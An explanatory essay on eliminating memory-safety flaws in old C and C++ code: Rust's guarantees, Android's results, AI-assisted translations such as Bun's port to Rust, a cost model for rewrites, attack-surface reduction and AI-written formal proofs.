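The third line frees the block, and the fourth reads it anyway. This is a use after free, the same mistake as in curl's code for closing failed transfers. A C compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, accepts these lines with at most a warning. In a large program the last two lines may be in different files, and neither looks wrong by itself.

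The same steps in Rust look like this:

```rust
let name = String::from("alice");
drop(name);
println!("{}", name);
```

The Rust compiler refuses to build this program. Every value in Rust has exactly one owner. The `drop` function takes ownership of the text and releases its memory, so `name` owns nothing after the second line, and the compiler rejects any further use of it. Code can also borrow a value without owning it. The compiler allows either any number of borrowers that only read the value or one that can change it at a time, and no borrower may outlast the owner. The compiler checks these rules while building the program, so the checks don't slow the program down when it runs.

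Another common memory error is reading or writing past the end of a list. The compiler often can't know how long a list will be, so a Rust program checks the position as it runs and stops if the position is out of range. An attacker may still crash a service this way, but can't use the error to read its secrets or take control of it.

Rust doesn't prevent logic errors. It also lets programmers mark sections of code as "unsafe", where they can use memory addresses that the compiler doesn't check. They need this to control hardware or to call libraries written in C, and a memory error in such a library is as dangerous to a Rust program as to a C program.

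About 4% of the Rust code in Google's Android system is in unsafe sections, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). One unsafe section, in the image library CrabbyAVIF, could write past the end of a block of memory. Google caught the mistake before release. Android's memory allocator, which hands out blocks to programs, would have stopped an attack anyway, because it surrounds large blocks with off-limits areas, and a program that writes into one crashes.

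### Fixing a thousand flaws at once

Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, argues in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* that teams that fix the surge of newly found flaws one at a time will fall behind or have no time for anything else. He wants them to look for flaws that share a cause, then eliminate the cause.

His example is an old business application of a few hundred thousand lines, in which every database query was open to attack. Each page built its queries by gluing text together:

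```
"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types something like `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name, and the database reads part of the input as a command and returns every user. Gaynor's team wrote one new function that takes the query and the visitor's input separately, so the database never treats input as a command. They moved every query to it, many with a simple search and replace. An automatic check then rejected any new code that queried the database in another way. The team removed thousands of flaws in a week or two, and the flaws did not return. Fixing 2,000 flaws separately, at an hour each, would have taken one person a year.

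Gaynor expects overwhelmed teams to object that they have no time for large changes, but he argues that they will never catch up otherwise. He recommends that they accept slightly slower repairs while they make the changes in small steps that are each useful. He says such changes could remove six of the ten most common causes of the flaws attacked in 2025, including the top three.

The SQL case is unusually easy because a program can find every database query in a codebase, and the safe function does the same job as the old code. Memory errors in C have no such simple fix, because almost any line can cause one. Removing them as a class means changing the language the code is written in, which is a far larger job. Gaynor's employer sells tools that do this.

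### Android: safe new code beside old code

Google began writing new parts of Android in Rust and largely left the old C and C++ code alone. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025. Lbath and colleagues rate this as strong evidence for memory-safe languages, a rating they gave to none of the other 14 defences they graded.

The number of memory errors in Android fell along with their share. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024. Other kinds of flaw became more common, which also lowered the share. If 223 was 76% of the total in 2019 and just under 50 was 24% in 2024, the number of other flaws rose from about 70 to about 150.

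Vander Stoep, who works on Android security at Google, estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory flaws per million lines, based on one near miss in about five million lines. The figure for Android's C and C++ code is about 1,000. The comparison favors Rust because researchers have had far longer to search the older C and C++ code for flaws. Even if the Rust code had 99 more flaws, its rate would be 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the C and C++ rate.

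Making code safer also took Google less time than expected. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes of similar size, and Google had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many of the same developers worked in both languages, but Google did not assign the languages at random, so Rust may have gone to the tidier projects.

Google leaves old code alone because it gradually gets safer. People keep finding and fixing flaws in code that no longer changes, while new code brings new mistakes. The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%* reports that Google therefore prefers to make Rust work alongside C++ rather than rewrite everything.

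The flaw lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured in other projects allow a rough test. If Google had stopped adding memory errors entirely in 2019 and the existing ones lasted four years on average, yearly discoveries would have fallen to e^(−5/4), or 29%, of their 2019 level by 2024, which is 64 flaws. The actual number was lower, even though Google was still writing some C++. Old flaws therefore disappeared fast enough to explain the result, perhaps with help from defences such as the allocator.

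The surge of 2026 is a harder test, because people reported severe flaws at least ten years old several times as often as in 2025. At a steady rate of decay with an average lifetime of four years, about one flaw in twelve (e^(−10/4)) survives for a decade, so some flaws this old are expected. But a steady rate doesn't allow for a sudden jump in how fast people find them. The better explanation is that older tools had almost no chance of finding some of these flaws, so old code looked cleaner than it was.

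Easier flaw-finding weakens the reasoning behind Google's policy more than the policy itself. Writing new code in Rust still prevents new memory errors, and each old flaw that an owner finds and fixes is gone for good. But the owner now has to search the old code as hard as attackers do. Google's published figures stop in 2025, so they can't show how Android's old code has fared since. If memory errors make up a larger share of the 2026 flaws, the old code was in worse shape than the earlier decline in memory errors suggested.

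### What AI translation has achieved

Owners who don't want to wait for old code to improve can translate it into another language. The largest published port to Rust is of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Its author, Jarred Sumner, works for Anthropic, which uses Bun inside its coding tool Claude Code. Bun was written in Zig, a language that, like C, leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. A programmer might write in a comment that whoever calls a function must release a block of memory afterwards, but nothing enforces the rule.

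In its guide to large migrations, Anthropic (2026) describes the procedure, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* adds some of the numbers:

1. Sumner and Claude wrote a rulebook for turning Zig into Rust, and listed the places where a direct translation would not work because the Zig code didn't state who owned a block of memory.
2. One agent translated three files with the rulebook and another translated them as an experienced Rust programmer would. Comparing the results exposed two serious mistakes in the rules.
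3. Some 64 agents translated all 535,496 lines in about two days. Two other reviews, whose job was to find fault, checked each change.
4. Agents fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in roughly 12 hours.
5. Agents repaired the new program until it passed all of Bun's existing tests.

When the same mistake appeared in many files, Sumner changed the rulebook and had the agents translate those files again. The whole port took less than two weeks and produced about a million lines of Rust. At public prices, the model usage would have cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of the original code. Anthropic says migrating a million lines used to cost $3 million to $4 million and take four years.

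The team found and fixed 19 things that the port had broken. About 4% of the new code is unsafe, the same share as in Android's Rust. Bun became 2% to 5% faster, and a test that builds a project 2,000 times used 609 MB of memory instead of 6,745 MB. Claude Code has used the new version since 17 June 2026. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, said in July that hardly anyone had noticed the change.

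These results show that agents can translate a large program that people rely on, but they are weaker evidence that the translation is secure. Nobody has published a count of Bun's vulnerabilities before and after, and the 19 regressions are only the ones that users or tests ran into. Reading a million lines at 500 an hour would take one person a year and cost $200,000, more than the translation cost. The security fixes that agents drafted often passed the available tests without being correct, and a translation that relies on tests can fail in the same way.

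Bun was also a convenient case because its tests were in TypeScript, a third language, so they could run against both versions unchanged. Much old C code has few tests, or tests that call internal functions the new version won't have. Anthropic suggests building a substitute for the missing tests. Mike Krieger, another of its employees, had no ready-made test suite when he translated a Python tool into 165,000 lines of TypeScript, so he compared the two versions in seven realistic scenarios. He threw away two complete attempts before keeping the third. The goal was speed, since Python already prevents most memory errors.

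Translations from C have been much smaller. Lbath and colleagues cite two research systems, Syzygy (2024) and SafeTrans (2025), and conclude that models have translated C programs of at most a few thousand lines into safe Rust. Syzygy translates a program's tests along with its code, and runs the original program to gather information about how it behaves. In *I Spent $174 Transpiling 12 Open-Source C Projects (28K Lines) to Rust*, Momeu (2026) translated projects averaging 2,300 lines for less than one cent a line, a fiftieth of the price per line for Bun. Small programs probably cost less per line because few parts depend on each other and there is less to test.

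Andreas Kling, lead developer of the new web browser Ladybird, used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to translate parts of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust (Willison, 2026). He chose what to translate and directed the work himself, starting with self-contained parts that already had extensive tests.

Other projects are more ambitious. DARPA's TRACTOR programme ("Translating All C to Rust") funds research into automating this translation to the standard of a skilled programmer. The programmer vjeux quotes a Microsoft post with the goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code" for the company's largest C and C++ codebases. Sumner's port of Bun was faster than that, but Bun has one author who knows all of it, while thousands of people wrote Microsoft's codebases.

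### When a rewrite pays

The owner of old code can compare the cost of rewriting it with the cost of keeping it. Keeping it means handling its flaws as people find them, which costs less each year as the flaws run out. Let c be the cost of the first year, d the share of the remaining flaws that people find each year, and r the discount rate, which makes a later expense count for less than one today. If the owner pays at the end of each year, then:

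cost of keeping = c / (1 + r) + c(1 − d) / (1 + r)² + c(1 − d)² / (1 + r)³ + … = c / (r + d)

A rewrite costs R, the price of the work itself, plus F, the cost of the flaws it introduces. It pays when:

R + F < c / (r + d)

Here c should include only flaws that the rewrite would remove, so a move to Rust gets no credit for logic errors.

Cheaper searching increases c, because people find more flaws each year, but it also increases d. If the code has S flaws and each costs h to handle, the first year costs c = h × d × S, and so:

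cost of keeping = h × S × d / (r + d)

At a discount rate (r) of 5%, the fraction d / (r + d) is 0.67 when people find 10% of the flaws each year (d = 0.1) and 0.91 when they find half (d = 0.5). Going from 10% to half makes the yearly bill five times as large but raises the total by only 36%. The total can't exceed h × S, the cost of handling every flaw once, however fast people search.

Suppose a library of 50,000 lines has 40 memory errors left to find, and each costs $800 to handle (eight hours at $100 an hour, as in the earlier example). Translating the library at Bun's price would cost about $15,000 in model charges. Suppose also that experts spend 250 hours checking the translation, for $25,000, and that the translation introduces five new flaws.

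A second program of the same size might read files from strangers on the internet. If attackers have a 5% chance of using each flaw before it is fixed, and a break-in costs $100,000, then each flaw, old or new, costs $5,000 more on average.

| | Quiet library, 10% found a year | Quiet library, 50% found a year | Exposed program, 10% found a year | Exposed program, 50% found a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
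| Cost per flaw | $800 | $800 | $5,800 | $5,800 |
| Cost in the first year | $3,200 | $16,000 | $23,200 | $116,000 |
| Total cost of keeping | $21,000 | $29,000 | $155,000 | $211,000 |
| Total cost of rewriting | $44,000 | $44,000 | $69,000 | $69,000 |
| Better choice | Keep | Keep | Rewrite | Rewrite |

Faster searching changes neither decision. Even if people found all of the quiet library's flaws tomorrow, those flaws would cost $32,000, which is still less than the cost of a rewrite. The exposed program was worth rewriting before searching got faster.

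The price of translation did change for the exposed program. Rewriting it by hand, at $3 to $4 a line, would have cost $150,000 to $200,000, plus $29,000 for new flaws, making the decision a close call at best. AI makes the choice easy mainly by writing the new code cheaply, and only secondarily by finding flaws in the old code.

Low-cost searching can still make a rewrite more worthwhile in other ways. A better model may find flaws that earlier tools could not, which increases S. If it doubled the number of flaws that could be found in the quiet library to 80, keeping the library would cost $58,000, more than rewriting it. If the supply of flaws never ran out, d would be close to zero, and a steady cost of $16,000 a year would have a present value of $320,000. Attackers may also find flaws sooner than owners do, which increases h. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether flaws are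 running out, and there isn't yet enough evidence in the public records to tell.

The rule can also be used to test Anthropic's claim that a year of fixes for memory errors can now justify a migration. At $800 per fix, Bun's $165,000 migration would pay off if people found about 113 such flaws in the first year and half of the remaining flaws each year after that. If they found a tenth of the remaining flaws each year, 31 in the first year would be enough. If the supply never shrank, ten a year would be enough. Code that programmers are still changing in an unsafe language is closer to the last case because they keep adding flaws. Anthropic's claim is plausible for Bun, which is under active development, but much weaker for code that nobody is changing.

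### Cheaper ways to protect old code

**Deleting exposed code.** Attackers can't exploit flaws in code they can't reach. Rohlf (2026), in *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*, argues for mapping which code a stranger can reach and closing off whatever a given installation doesn't need. He points out that fixing even a critical flaw gives the owner no information about the flaws that remain, while closing off code makes unknown flaws harder to exploit too.

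A team at Anthropic had Claude examine 25 open source projects and reported 493 issues. In OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely, Claude found about 4,500 lines of experimental cryptographic code that anyone could reach without logging in, even if the administrator had turned that algorithm off. OpenSSH read the visitor's key before checking whether it allowed that type of key (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning*).

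The repair was to check first. According to OpenSSH's notes for version 10.5, Rohlf suggested this change, which puts "at least some" of the code for reading keys out of a stranger's reach. Claude then found two gaps in the repair, one of which let a visitor lie about the type of key. Lbath and colleagues report that the work with Claude removed a fifth of the OpenSSH code that strangers could reach before logging in. In an older study of the Linux kernel that they cite, leaving out parts a machine didn't need removed 50% to 85% of the exposed code.

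Many of the other issues were logic errors that Rust would not have prevented. Claude found 162 combinations of security settings that programs accepted without warning, and 94 of them turned a protection off. In four unrelated projects, if an administrator blocked a computer by name and also switched off name lookups, the server compared the name with a numerical address, found no match, and let the computer in. In another program, two settings that had been there for 21 years together cancelled the requirement for visitors to present a certificate.

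*Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) quotes security researcher Halvar Flake calling this approach "the one thing that reliably works". It also takes little work, since moving a check or changing a default requires only a few lines of code. But it is limited because somebody may be using the feature, and a program has to leave some code exposed to do its job.

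Owners can also **isolate components**, so that a flaw in one doesn't give an attacker the rest. OpenSSH's developers have moved the login code into a separate program, as Linuxiac's *OpenSSH Splits Again* describes. The operating system keeps each program's memory separate, so an attacker who takes over the login code can't directly read the other programs' memory. Chrome's Site Isolation works the same way. Lbath and colleagues note that engineers have to do this work separately for each component, and they found no evaluation of AI agents doing it for larger systems.

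**Hardening the way old code runs.** Compilers can add checks to existing C and C++ programs, and allocators like Android's can make a program crash when it writes past the end of a block of memory. New hardware goes further by tagging each block and each address that points to it. If a program uses an old address after the block has a new tag, the processor stops it. Google's Pixel phones have this feature, and Apple has announced its own version. Provos cites the security researcher Dino Dai Zovi's observation that people may replace their devices faster than programmers can rewrite the world's C and C++. Relying on replacement works for phones, which last a few years, but not for pump controllers that run for twenty. Hardening also leaves the flaw in the code, and an attacker can still use it to crash the program.

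Provos recommends three protections that don't involve the code: hardware keys instead of passwords, blocking outgoing connections from servers by default, and letting machines run only approved programs. He analyzed published breaches and found that these measures would have hindered about 65% of them. A server that can't contact unknown addresses, for example, can't download an attacker's next tool. He also says AI now lets one engineer do work that used to take several specialists.

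Fuzzing can test only some of a program's possible inputs. A ten-byte file has about 10²⁴ possible contents, and trying them all at a million a second would take 38 billion years. Formal verification covers every input with a mathematical proof that the code can't crash, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step. The work used to be so slow that verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

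Anthropic and a company called Theorem had Claude turn existing fuzzing tests into exact statements that the program never crashes, misuses memory or fails its own checks, and then prove them. They did this for 239 test entry points in 123 open source libraries. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs in the process, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a flaw in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, that fuzzing had missed.

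Nobody needs to read the 180 million lines, because a checker rejects any invalid proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had argued ten months earlier that this makes proofs well suited to language models, which can try again after a rejection. A reviewer has to read only the statement that Claude proved, whereas people have to review AI-written patches and translations line by line or rely on tests.

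EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Claude's proofs for 123 libraries cover only the chosen entry points, inputs under 64 MB, and a model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V processor. Most phones and servers use other processors, for which the compiler produces different machine code. A program that never crashes can still let in the wrong user, and ruling that out requires stating exactly what the program should do. The team did this for one part of the Linux kernel, proving that its zlib compression follows the published standard.

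Companies that sell verification, such as Galois in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, present proofs as an alternative to racing to patch flaws. The evidence better supports *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, in which astrangeattractor recommends starting verification with widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines and protecting larger ones by other means. According to Lbath and colleagues, systems with proofs have mostly failed where they connect to code without proofs.

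These measures also affect the decision to rewrite. Suppose the owner of the exposed program removes access to unneeded code, isolates the rest and blocks outgoing connections, which cuts the expected loss from attacks by 90%. Each flaw then costs $1,300 instead of $5,800. Keeping the program costs $47,000 and rewriting it costs $46,500, so a rewrite saves only $500. An owner should take the cheap steps first and then see whether a rewrite is still worthwhile.

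### Who thinks rewrites are unavoidable

Few people who want to eliminate whole classes of flaw call for rewriting everything. Gaynor wants changes in small steps, Google writes new code in Rust and keeps its old code, and Provos prefers protections around the code. Lbath and colleagues advise maintainers to write new code in memory-safe languages and remove exposed code, but they note that the strong evidence covers only new code. Anthropic, which earns money when people translate whole programs, is the most enthusiastic about doing so.

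Governments have pushed for plans more than for rewrites. In October 2024, CISA and the FBI advised software makers with products written in memory-unsafe languages such as C to publish a memory-safety roadmap by 1 January 2026, showing which parts of their code they would deal with first. The advice carries no penalty. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives manufacturers a financial reason to act, because it requires them to provide security fixes for years, but it leaves the choice of language to them.

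Some maintainers refuse to rewrite their software in a safe language. Stenberg has kept curl in C, and in December 2024 he announced that the project would drop an optional component written in Rust because hardly anyone used it or worked on it. The developers of SQLite, a database built into most phones and browsers, say on their website that recoding it in a safe language would probably introduce far more bugs than it fixed, which means they expect a large F in the break-even rule.

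Maintainers also have reasons that the rule leaves out. It adds up everyone's time and losses, but a volunteer who spends eight hours on a flaw doesn't bear the losses from a break-in at a company that uses the program. To the volunteer, every program looks like the quiet library, though for its users it may be more like the exposed program. After a translation, a maintainer who has written C for 25 years would also have to judge reports and patches for code that no person wrote, in a language they know less well.

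Users who would gain from a rewrite could pay for one, but unless the maintainers adopt it, those users would have to maintain their own copy. A project whose maintainers want to switch can avoid much of this work by translating one exposed part at a time, as Ladybird is doing. SQLite's developers have a stronger argument than most against rewriting, because their program is stable and unusually well tested, so it probably has few memory errors left to remove. But AI translation depends most on thorough tests, so SQLite would be one of the easier large C programs to translate if its developers changed their minds.
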